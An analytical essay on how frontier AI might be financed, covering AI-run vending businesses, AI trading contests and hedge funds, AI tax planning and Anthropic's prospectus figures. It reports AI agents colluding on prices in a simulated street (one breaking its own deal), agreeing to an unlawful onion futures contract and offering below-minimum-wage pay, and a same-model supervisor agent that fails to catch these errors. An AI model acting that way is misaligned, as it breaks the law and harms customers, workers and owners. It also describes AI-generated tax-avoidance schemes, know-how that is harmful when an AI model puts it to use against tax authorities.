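The next phase partly supported this. Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes how newer models took over, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with software for tracking customers and the cost of each item. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared while the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring the model to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

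Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, the results don't show how much the stronger model contributed. If checklists and ordinary business software account for most of the improvement, a firm can get most of it without paying for a better model, which weakens the incentive to build powerful AI.

Anthropic also tried to automate supervision by adding a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the supervisor approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspected that the business had begun to make money in spite of the supervisor. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so the supervisor was poorly suited to catching the shopkeeper's mistakes. An agent for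 custom clothing and gifts was more useful, perhaps because it had a clearly different job.

Some of the mistakes could have been expensive for a larger firm. The agents were ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price, the kind of contract a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee stepped in. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A company that needs a person to prevent these mistakes saves only part of a manager's salary. In the second phase, people still had to rescue the agents from awkward dealings with customers, as well as deliver the goods and stack the shelves.

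Andon Labs has tested the same skills more widely. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had by then installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with AI agents making all the business decisions. It also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which a model manages a vending business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, daily fees and disruptions. The score is the average of five runs.

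In a newer test, three models ran competing machines on the same simulated street and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a year's full-time pay at the American federal minimum wage, though running one vending machine isn't a full-time job. Agreeing on prices with competitors is illegal in most countries, so a real owner might have had to pay much more than the machine earned.

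There is little evidence on how useful AI is for the decisions of large companies. On OpenAI's internal test of management consulting tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 31.3%. Consulting is closer to an executive's work than running a vending machine is. But the $100 million in the earlier example depends on whether a client who followed the advice would have earned more, and a score on such a test can't establish that.

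### What firms have gained

Surveys find that companies' use of AI is growing faster than its reported effect on profit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Use is less common among American firms in general. The share that told the US Census Bureau they use AI, in answer to an unchanged question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026.

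Software is the clearest case of work growing faster than results. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If coding used to take about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and speeding up nothing else would raise releases by 30%. Testing, design and review would then be the bottleneck. This is only an illustration, since 180% is the top of their range, but the same logic applies to the $86 review in GDPval.

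The profit figure may be flat because the gains will come later. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy, because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. If a firm gives its programmers AI but keeps its old approval process, the extra code will mostly wait for approval. The surveys fit a longer delay better than one of only a year or two, because with a short delay early adopters should have begun to report profits by now and the 37% should have started to rise.

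Competition might instead pass the gains on to customers. Suppose every firm in a market makes a product for $100 and sells it for $110. The first to adopt AI cuts its cost to $90 and earns $20 on each sale. Once its rivals do the same, the price falls to $100, so customers pay $10 less and every firm earns $10 on each sale, as it did before AI.

Freelance work offers some evidence of this. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers across about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7% after the release of ChatGPT. Profiles, education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Demand also shifted to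 cheaper freelancers.

Sellers with similar tools seem to find it harder to charge for being better, as the competition explanation predicts. But the study covers freelancers rather than companies, and it measures how clients choose, not how much anyone earns. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, so at least some sellers may be keeping part of the gain, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding.

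The figure may also be flat because the savings are still small. A 15% saving on the tasks a firm uses AI for, as in the GPT-5 calculation, is hard to see in a large company's accounts, especially if only a few departments use AI.

It matters a great deal to the makers of AI which explanation is right. Competition among customers doesn't reduce what they will pay. In the example, a firm that gave up AI would make no profit, because its costs and its price would both be $100 a unit. It would therefore pay up to $10 a unit to keep using AI, even though its profit is no higher than before AI arrived. It would pay even more for a stronger model if it could get one before its rivals. AI makers can therefore have a strong incentive to build better systems even when their customers' profits are flat, provided that competition among the makers doesn't drive down their own prices.

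A long delay would weaken the incentive while it lasts. A firm whose approvals take three weeks gains little from a model that writes code in one hour instead of two, and it may cancel its subscription before it has reorganised. AI makers would then depend on investors willing to wait. But the delay would favour models whose work needed no checking, or that could also do the testing and approval. Such models would remove the bottleneck without requiring the firm to reorganise, so customers would have good reason to pay for them even while seeing little return from the models they already use.

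## Could profits from trading pay for powerful AI?

A company that trades with its own AI doesn't have to find customers and wait for them to reorganise, as a company that sells AI to other firms does. Its gains arrive in cash, and prices quickly show whether its predictions made or lost money. It also doesn't share the gain with a customer, whereas other AI makers capture only a small share of the value their AI creates. These advantages explain why Tyler took his "super trader" scenario seriously.

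Trading profits might pay for research on powerful AI, or the effort to predict markets might lead developers to more general machines. Either would support the argument that companies will be first, but both have limits.

### Why trading profits stop growing

When traders act on what they learn, prices move to reflect it. Suppose a share costs $10 and an AI works out from public documents that it is worth $12. As the AI's owner buys, the price rises, and at $12 there is no profit left to make. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices can never reflect all available information, because nobody would then earn anything by gathering it. Prices stay inaccurate by just enough to cover what traders spend on becoming informed.

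AI that lowers the cost of finding mispricings can make a trader rich only if other traders lack it. If research costs fall for everyone, so does each trader's reward. Suppose a mispricing is worth $3 million and finding it takes $1 million of research. Three traders can share the gain and break even. If AI reduces the research cost to $10,000, 300 traders can share the gain, and each earns $10,000, just enough to cover the research.

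Trading methods can also become less profitable as other investors learn them. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) tracked 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of the original studies' data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% is an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical fluke. The further fall suggests that investors read the papers and traded on them. Trading firms therefore have good reason to keep their methods secret, whereas a company that sells its best model to the public also makes it available to rival traders.

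Trading profits are also limited because large orders move prices against the trader. A common approximation is that the percentage cost of this effect grows with the square root of the order's size. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a share will rise by 1%, and the effect costs 0.2% on an order of $10 million. The trader makes $80,000. An order of $90 million costs 0.6% and makes $360,000, but one of $250 million costs the full 1% and makes nothing. The most profitable order is about $111 million, which makes about $370,000, and having more capital would not increase that profit.

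Better predictions help much more than extra capital. If the AI could predict a 2% price rise, the best order would be four times as large and the profit eight times as large, about $3 million. An AI could also run many copies of itself to look for separate opportunities. So the limit on a single trade doesn't by itself limit how much a trader can earn if their AI keeps improving.

Such a trader would still depend on other people's losses. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that advance knowledge can be worth a lot to its owner but almost nothing to society. If an AI learns a day early that a drug trial has failed, its owner can sell the company's shares before the price falls, leaving the buyers with the loss. A trader can therefore capture more value than it creates, whereas Nordhaus's innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. But people who repeatedly lose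 to a better-informed trader can trade less or stop, which leaves less to win. A labour-saving tool doesn't have this problem, because its users gain too.

### What the best-known fund could pay for

James Simons, whose earnings Tyler cited, founded the investment firm Renaissance Technologies. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* reports that Medallion, the firm's main fund, had earned $100 billion in trading profits since 1988, with an average return of 66% a year before fees. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund had no losing year before fees in 31 years. Fortune (2024) put its average return after fees at almost 40% a year through 2023.

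Renaissance keeps the fund small. According to Quartr, an investment research company, the limit is around $15 billion, and each year the fund pays out the excess to its investors, who are employees and their families. A 66% return on $15 billion is $9.9 billion a year, of which investors would receive about $5.9 billion after fees. Both figures are higher than the average over the fund's whole history, which is $3.2 billion a year ($100 billion over 31 years).

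The limit is evidence that trading profits stop growing. In a 2019 paper summarised by CXO Advisory, the finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 left in Medallion from 1988 to 2018 would have grown to $398.7 million before fees, a return of 63.3% a year. At that rate, $15 billion would become about $2 trillion in ten years. The managers would be unlikely to take their money out every year if they believed they could do this, so they presumably expect that more capital would lower the return.

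The largest AI data centres draw around a gigawatt of power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that one of that size costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At the lower price, Medallion's profit before fees would pay for one in about five years. If the equipment also lasts about five years, the fund could keep one data centre equipped indefinitely, but it would have nothing left for electricity, researchers or its own investors. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion from investors. Either sum is more than Medallion earned in its first three decades.

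Medallion also gives some reason to doubt that trading leads to general intelligence. Simons became rich by finding patterns in prices, but as far as outsiders know, decades of this work didn't lead Renaissance to a general AI. Most of the profit went to employees. An owner who can earn 66% a year has little financial reason to spend those profits on research that might never make money.

### Whether language models can trade

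Language models might trade better than older programs because they can use company reports and news as well as prices. A researcher could check this with a back-test, which replays past prices and has the model trade as if they were current. But if a model was trained on text up to 2024, that text probably included reports that Nvidia's shares soared in 2023. If the model buys Nvidia in a replay of 2023, the trade may reflect hindsight rather than forecasting skill.

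Telling a model to ignore information after a certain date doesn't reliably work. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that language models could recall exact values of economic indicators from their training data, even when told to use only information from before an earlier cut-off date. Researchers can hide names and dates, but a model can often infer them from the rest of the text. A trustworthy test therefore has to use prices from after the model's training, or live trading.

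From 17 October to 3 November 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six AI models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's V3.1 about 5%. The other four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, each lost between about 31% and 63%.

The strongest models didn't do better in longer tests either. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had 21 models manage portfolios of American shares and of bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, for 50 days at live prices. Models that ranked higher on a popular chatbot leaderboard didn't trade better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) covers two months of daily trading in shares and cryptocurrencies. The results depended less on the model than on the agent's design, meaning the instructions and procedures built around the model. If that holds generally, a trading firm would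 gain more from redesigning its agent than from paying for a better model.

These tests are too short to reliably distinguish skill from luck. Let S be a trader's average yearly return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that return, a measure of how much it varies from year to year. After T years, the average is about S × √T standard errors above zero, and statisticians usually want at least two before they rule out luck. Medallion, the most successful trading fund in the world, had an average return of 66.1% and a standard deviation of 31.7%, which give an S of about 2 without subtracting a benchmark. One year of results would therefore be enough to reveal its skill, but a two-month test could easily have missed it, since two months would give only 2 × √(1/6), or about 0.8 standard errors. A trader with an S of 0.5 would need 16 years to reach two standard errors.

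The same arithmetic weakens the case for trading as a driving problem. Profits and losses arrive quickly, but a developer may need years to learn whether a new version of an AI trades better than the old one. Developers can tell sooner if the program makes thousands of small, independent bets a day, because luck averages out. But those bets mostly exploit short-lived patterns in prices, which requires little of the broad understanding that Tyler hoped trading would require. Newer models may well trade better than those of 2025, but showing it would take a long record of live trading.

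### How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models, paid for DeepSeek, an AI developer near the frontier. Liang Wenfeng founded High-Flyer with two university classmates after they had begun trading during the global financial crisis, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). In 2023 Liang turned part of the fund's AI research unit into DeepSeek, a separate company.

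High-Flyer had already bought the chips before the United States banned their export to China. It built a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100 chips in 2020 for 200 million yuan, and one of about 10,000 a year later for 1 billion yuan (roughly $155 million), according to the firm's websites and posts reviewed by the Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista. DeepSeek's engineers describe the larger cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). They chose a cheaper version of the A100 and wrote their own software to connect the chips, which they estimated roughly halved the construction cost while providing 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own system.

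Trading gave High-Flyer the money and AI researchers for DeepSeek, but the expectation of more profit doesn't seem to have been Liang's main reason for spending the money. In an interview for 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he described the large models as "not directly related to quants or finance". Fortune (2025) reports that he compared buying the chips to buying a piano, because High-Flyer could afford it and had people who were eager to play. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside investors had little interest at the time because DeepSeek had no business model. So High-Flyer covered the costs from its own research budget.

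In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that it considered comparable to leading closed models such as GPT-4o. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had made to comply with American export rules.

High-Flyer's revenue for 2025 may have exceeded $700 million, according to an investment manager quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). That could pay for about 125 training runs like V3's. But the rent for a training run leaves out most of what DeepSeek had to pay for, including salaries and the chips it used for other work. The report's cost figure also excludes earlier research and the experiments that compared possible designs. Patel and colleagues were confident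 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and estimated its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. High-Flyer also used some of this equipment for trading.

The estimates come from outsiders and may be too high. If High-Flyer's revenue in its best year was around $700 million, the $1.6 billion estimate is more than it would earn in two such years, even before paying salaries. But the revenue figure excludes what the owners earned on their own money in the funds, so the estimate isn't impossible.

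*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model with 32 billion parameters, shows how much chip time experiments can add. Its developers tried four settings for one step of post-training, the final phase of training, which tunes a model's behaviour. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four took nearly 37,000 hours of chip time. DeepSeek counted 5,000 for all of V3's post-training, though the comparison is loose because the chips and models differ. A developer who reports only the final run with the best setting leaves out the chip time spent finding that setting.

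### What happened when the costs rose

High-Flyer could not cover DeepSeek's costs for long. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* described DeepSeek as fully funded by High-Flyer, with no plans to raise money. In 2026 DeepSeek began raising money to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). It had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) by June.

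Liang kept control of DeepSeek when it took outside money. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that most outside investors had to invest through a partnership he manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. He also told them he would put AGI research ahead of short-term profit. He contributed about 20 billion yuan himself, twice as much as the technology company Tencent, the largest outside investor, according to Huxiu's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026).

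The second round, later that year, was about twice as large. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives a final target of about 105.5 billion yuan. Tencent and the battery maker CATL contributed the most, and the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom also invested. Even if all of Liang's 20 billion yuan came from trading, that would be only about 13% of the money in the two rounds. The second round alone, at around $15 billion, was more than twenty times High-Flyer's estimated 2025 revenue.

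That estimate also came from an unusually good year. High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, and the investment manager assumed that the firm charged clients 1% of their money plus 20% of their gains. CFi.CN's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026) reports that all nine funds with published results lost more than 20% in July 2026, and that all but one were down for the year. If the funds ended the year with losses, a firm on those terms would normally collect only the 1%, which is around $100 million on the 70 billion yuan that High-Flyer manages. The losses show how unreliable DeepSeek's original source of income was, but they don't explain why it turned to outside investors, because it had already completed its first funding round.

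A developer that depends on a fund like High-Flyer's may lose its trading income just when outside investors become reluctant to pay for AI. High-Flyer had moved entirely to funds that hold shares and try to beat an index, and such funds fall when the market falls. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026) links the July losses to a sharp fall in AI-related shares as investors worried about a bubble. DeepSeek's investors stayed with it in 2026, but it could not have counted on that.

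Trading profits can therefore fund the start of a frontier developer, if the owner of a very profitable fund wants to build AI and starts early enough. They probably can't sustain one at current costs. Even Medallion's profits would support only about one large data centre, and DeepSeek needed outside capital within three years of its founding. An AI that traded far better than any other could change this, because profits can rise much faster than the quality of predictions. But most of the money to build that AI would have to come from other sources.

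## Could tax planning pay for powerful AI?

Tax planning, like trading, can turn better reasoning directly into money. If an AI finds a lawful way to cut a company's tax bill by $100 million, the company is $100 million better off.

AI could help with four kinds of tax work: preparation, planning, avoidance and evasion. Preparation means calculating what a taxpayer owes and completing the forms. The other three try to reduce what the taxpayer owes, and *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) distinguishes them by how they would fare in court. Planning would survive a challenge from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. Avoidance would not, so the taxpayer would owe the tax and perhaps a penalty. Evasion typically involves fraud, such as lying to the IRS, and can lead to prosecution. Other writers also use "avoidance" for lawful schemes, and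 it is often unclear whether a scheme is lawful until a court rules.

### Preparing returns

Language models were still poor at calculating tax in mid-2025. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 51 fairly simple American returns, giving them all the information they needed. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right on 32% of returns, or 52% allowing errors of up to $5 a line. Many of the small errors arose because models applied percentage rates when the IRS requires taxpayers to look up the amount in a table, in one case giving $2,789 instead of $2,792. Models also made larger mistakes, for example about who qualifies for tax credits.

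Newer models may do much better, but ordinary tax software already does these calculations correctly. A model could collect the documents, enter the figures and leave the arithmetic to that software. Researchers are testing a similar division of labour for legal reasoning. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) takes as its baseline a model that reads the statutes and the facts of a case and calculates the tax by itself. The alternative combines the model with a program that applies formal rules exactly. If cheap models and conventional software are enough to prepare returns, companies have little reason to pay for powerful AI to do it.

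### Why tax law suits machine search

Finding new ways to reduce tax is harder, and better AI could be worth much more there. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls loopholes "hacks", meaning that they follow a system's rules but subvert their intent. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021), he compares the tax code to software that takes in a year's financial information and produces an amount owed. In this comparison, loopholes are security holes, and tax lawyers and accountants search for them. He gives the example of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", in which technology companies moved profits to places with little or no tax by assigning intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries.

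Schneier explains in *When AIs Start Hacking* that an AI looking for hacks needs formal rules, a goal and feedback. Tax law largely provides the first two, because its rules are written down and the tax owed is a single number to minimise. Feedback is harder to get, because although a program can instantly calculate the tax under a given reading of the law, it may take years to learn whether a court accepts that reading.

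There are also far more combinations of rules than people can check. Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted about 1.7 million words in the American tax code and 11.4 million in the Treasury's regulations, along with more than 50,000 court decisions. If there are 100,000 separate legal authorities, they would form about 5 billion pairs and 167 trillion groups of three. Taxpayers can also combine different kinds of entities. Hedge funds, for example, lawfully use separate management companies, offshore funds and several layers of partnerships, though The Tax Adviser warns that these must comply with anti-abuse rules.

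A scheme sold by the accounting firm PwC shows how two rules can interact. Some American companies had cash in foreign subsidiaries and would have owed tax if they had brought it home as a dividend. They would also have owed tax if the subsidiary had bought shares in its American parent. In that case, the law measured the taxable amount by the "basis" of the shares, which is usually what the buyer paid. But a 1974 IRS ruling implied that a company had a basis of zero in shares it acquired by issuing its own. PwC therefore had the foreign subsidiary give cash and some of its own shares to a new American subsidiary in return for that company's shares. This brought the cash to the United States, and the taxable amount was supposedly zero. The ruling had looked unfavourable to taxpayers, since a low basis normally means a larger taxable gain. The IRS revoked it in 2006, after the scheme came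 to light.

### What AI has found so far

Researchers at MIT and the MITRE Corporation built a program called STEALTH that evolves tax schemes and audit rules against each other. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, describe how it works. Each scheme is a sequence of transactions between taxpayers and partnerships. Each audit rule gives weights to suspicious events, and the weights must add up to one because auditors have limited resources. If a scheme creates a deductible loss d and has an audit score a, which stands for the likelihood of an audit, its fitness is

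d × (1 − a).

The audit rules score the negative of this. The program keeps the fitter schemes and rules, recombines them, makes random changes and repeats.

The test was whether STEALTH could rediscover a known scheme called iBOB. In the example, a taxpayer's share of a hotel is worth $198 and has a basis of $119, so selling it would give him a taxable gain of $79. Instead, a family trust he controls buys the share from one of his partnerships with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to pay. The trust then uses a partnership rule to raise the basis to $198, which eliminates the gain. STEALTH found iBOB in 34 of 100 runs when the audit rules could not detect it. When the rules could detect it, the scheme was unable to spread.

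STEALTH searched a very small part of tax law, because the researchers had coded the relevant rules by hand and supplied the trust, the partnerships and the hotel. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) also translates law into a formal language that a planning program can search, but doing this for a whole tax code is expensive. Language models can write transactions and audit rules more flexibly. *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025) used one language model as the planner and another as the auditor. The planner consistently found iBOB, as well as variants more effective than those already known.

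Language models can also work directly from the text of the law. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on 36 known American tax schemes, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. For each scheme, the models were given the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert gave full marks if the strategy worked under the law provided, met the goal and made basic commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 11 of the 36 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7.

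One of o1-preview's strategies, which appeared to be new, uses a fund that holds two opposite bets, so one gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and each bet moves by $100. The fund closes the losing bet first, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss. Other investors then put in money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%, and later that year the fund closes the winning bet. The taxpayer reports a $10 gain, leaving a net loss of $80 to deduct from other income, although the bets broke even. The other investors have a net gain of $80, so they would presumably need to be exempt from tax or have losses of their own.

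The strategy is probably worth less commercially than its full marks suggest. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), the same three researchers judge that it would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS. They still describe it as a wake-up call about the risks AI poses to tax revenues.

Models were also unreliable at checking strategies. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it would fail, and asked newer models whether the result was still potentially viable. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20 of the broken schemes, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14, and OpenAI's o3 accepted 12. An expert therefore still has to check each proposal, and many tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Even if a check took nine hours and cost $9,000, a success rate of 11 in 36 would put the cost of checking at about $29,000 for each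 strategy that passed. That is little compared with a saving of $100 million, and an adviser can sell the same strategy to many clients. A low success rate therefore matters much less here than in freelance work, where the checking could cost as much as the job.

### How much a seller could earn

If corporate tax receipts are $500 billion a year, AI tax planning cuts them by 5%, and the seller keeps 10% of the saving, the seller would earn $2.5 billion a year. Before expenses, that would cover the cost of the $10 billion project in the earlier investment example in four years, but a $50 billion data centre would take 20. Work for wealthy individuals would add to this income.

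Some estimates of lost tax are much larger, but most of that money isn't available to a seller of AI. Schneier cites an estimate that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in tax in 2017. Human advisers had already found those savings, so an AI that only replaced the advisers could earn no more than their fees. Blair-Stanek and colleagues put the cost of tax-minimisation schemes at over $600 billion a year, citing IRS projections of the "tax gap". That gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time, so it leaves out lawful planning and includes people who simply don't pay. It also includes evasion, which a reputable company couldn't openly sell. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind STEALTH, reports that taxpayers used partnerships and similar entities to underreport more than $91 billion of income a year between 2006 and 2009. At a tax rate of 25%, that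 would be about $23 billion in tax.

The seller might not be an AI company either. A client wants a legal opinion and someone to defend the strategy if the IRS challenges it, and an accounting or law firm can provide both. The firm can buy access to a general model for a tiny fraction of what it charges the client. In the GPT-5 example, OpenAI similarly received 76 cents for work worth far more. An AI company could keep the whole saving by using a strategy on its own taxes, but it has little tax to save if it makes losses.

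### What limits the return

American courts can reject a tax strategy that complies with every written rule. Under the "economic substance" doctrine, they can disallow transactions that have no real economic effect or business purpose apart from reducing tax. The two bets in o1-preview's strategy cancel out, so a court might well question their purpose. A program that minimises the calculated tax will tend to find schemes of this kind unless it can also predict how judges will apply the doctrine.

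The risk of losing in court reduces what clients will pay. Let T be the tax a strategy saves, c the chance that the IRS challenges it, l the chance that the taxpayer then loses, and f the penalty as a share of the tax. Ignoring interest and legal costs, the strategy is worth on average

T × (1 − c × l × (1 + f)).

Suppose T is $100 million, c is 50%, l is 80% and f is 20%. The strategy is then worth $52 million. If the taxpayer has to report it and the IRS is certain to challenge it, the value falls to $4 million, less than a seller's fee of 10%. Disclosure can protect a taxpayer from penalties if the strategy has a reasonable basis in law, and in that case the value would be $20 million.

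Secrecy is therefore valuable, but American rules make it hard to sell a tax strategy confidentially. A strategy must be reported to the IRS when the adviser asks the client to keep it confidential or promises to return part of the fee if the IRS successfully challenges it. Without confidentiality, the client can show the idea to a cheaper adviser. This is Arrow's problem of selling information, and each new user also makes the IRS more likely to notice the strategy. Income from the strategy can then fade, much as profits from a trading method do when others learn it.

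Lawful planning is worth more because l is close to zero. In *Summa Holdings*, exporters used their tax-free retirement accounts to own companies that collected tax-exempt commissions on exports. The IRS challenged the arrangement, but an appeals court allowed it because Congress had deliberately enacted both tax breaks. Only a change in the law can stop such a strategy, and that may take a long time. Schneier points out that tax legislation is especially contentious in the United States, and that it can be unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should fix a loophole.

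The IRS can act faster than Congress, but the courts may take years to settle a dispute. In 2015, the IRS began requiring taxpayers to report "basket options", which investors had used to postpone tax and turn short-term gains into long-term ones. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Tax Court agreed with the IRS on ten of these transactions in April 2025. A seller may therefore collect fees for years before a strategy fails, and may have found a replacement by then. After the IRS learned to detect a shelter called BOSS, promoters developed a variant, "Son of BOSS", that the agency's new audits missed.

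### Why tax authorities would buy AI too

Tax planning mostly moves money from the state to taxpayers, whereas an AI that does useful work creates new value. Because the state loses that money, governments have a strong reason to buy AI themselves. In the example, the seller earns $2.5 billion a year but the treasury loses $25 billion, so preventing the loss would be worth up to ten times what the seller earns. An AI company could in principle earn more by helping the state find loopholes than by helping companies use them.

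The IRS receives about 261 million tax returns and 4.6 billion information returns a year, and by 2022 it was already applying machine learning to its data to find patterns that human auditors would miss. But it can find a scheme this way only after enough people have used it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed their Shelter Check software so that Congress, judges and the IRS could test new rules before adopting them. Testing one new rule against 100,000 existing authorities takes 100,000 comparisons, about 50,000 times fewer than it would take to compare every pair of existing authorities. The team has since shared its 36 schemes with IRS researchers.

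Private firms may be ahead. Companies such as Blue J already sell AI for tax research, and accounting firms have good reason to keep secret any tool that finds loopholes. A member of the Shelter Check team told Fox Business for *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on* that a larger and better-funded corporate effort could be making faster progress. To guard against this, the team proposed in 2022 requiring taxpayers to report strategies found with AI, except those found with tools available to the general public. That rule would not have covered the strategy o1-preview found, because the model was publicly available.

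Schneier expects AI to favour governments over tax avoiders in the long run, because governments can fix loopholes in new rules before they take effect. He thinks the transition is more dangerous, since the IRS could not cope with even dozens of newly discovered loopholes in existing law. The transition would also be the most profitable period for a company selling AI tax planning, but even $2.5 billion a year would cover only a small part of a frontier developer's costs. The company would then need another source of income as governments closed the old loopholes.

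## Who pays for frontier AI now, and for what?

Most of the money for frontier AI now comes from customers who pay to use general models, from investors and lenders who expect those customers to pay far more later, and from technology companies that spend profits from their older businesses on data centres.

The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before its shares began trading in November. An American prospectus has to include audited accounts for past years, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the figures for 2026 are unaudited. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so most of its figures come from unnamed people.

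### What sales cover

Anthropic's sales now pay for nearly all of its operating costs, which include training new models and running existing ones. The table's annual and half-year figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and its figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Rijo. Operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs that sales covered |
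|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million | 11% |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million | 36% |
| January to September 2026 | $33,242 million | $1,260 million | 96% |

Anthropic's loss for 2025 includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement, without which sales would have covered 41% of costs. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, but lost $567 million in the third. It attributed that loss mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and to $5.0 billion of computing rented on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead.

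Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but the company didn't spend most of that money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of the loss reflects notes that investors can convert into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion on hand, so Anthropic still has most of its investors' money.

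For every $100 that customers paid in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $55 on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It spent about $19 more on sales, marketing and partners, and about $30 on everything else, including researchers. A year earlier, it spent $201 on computing and infrastructure for every $100 customers paid.

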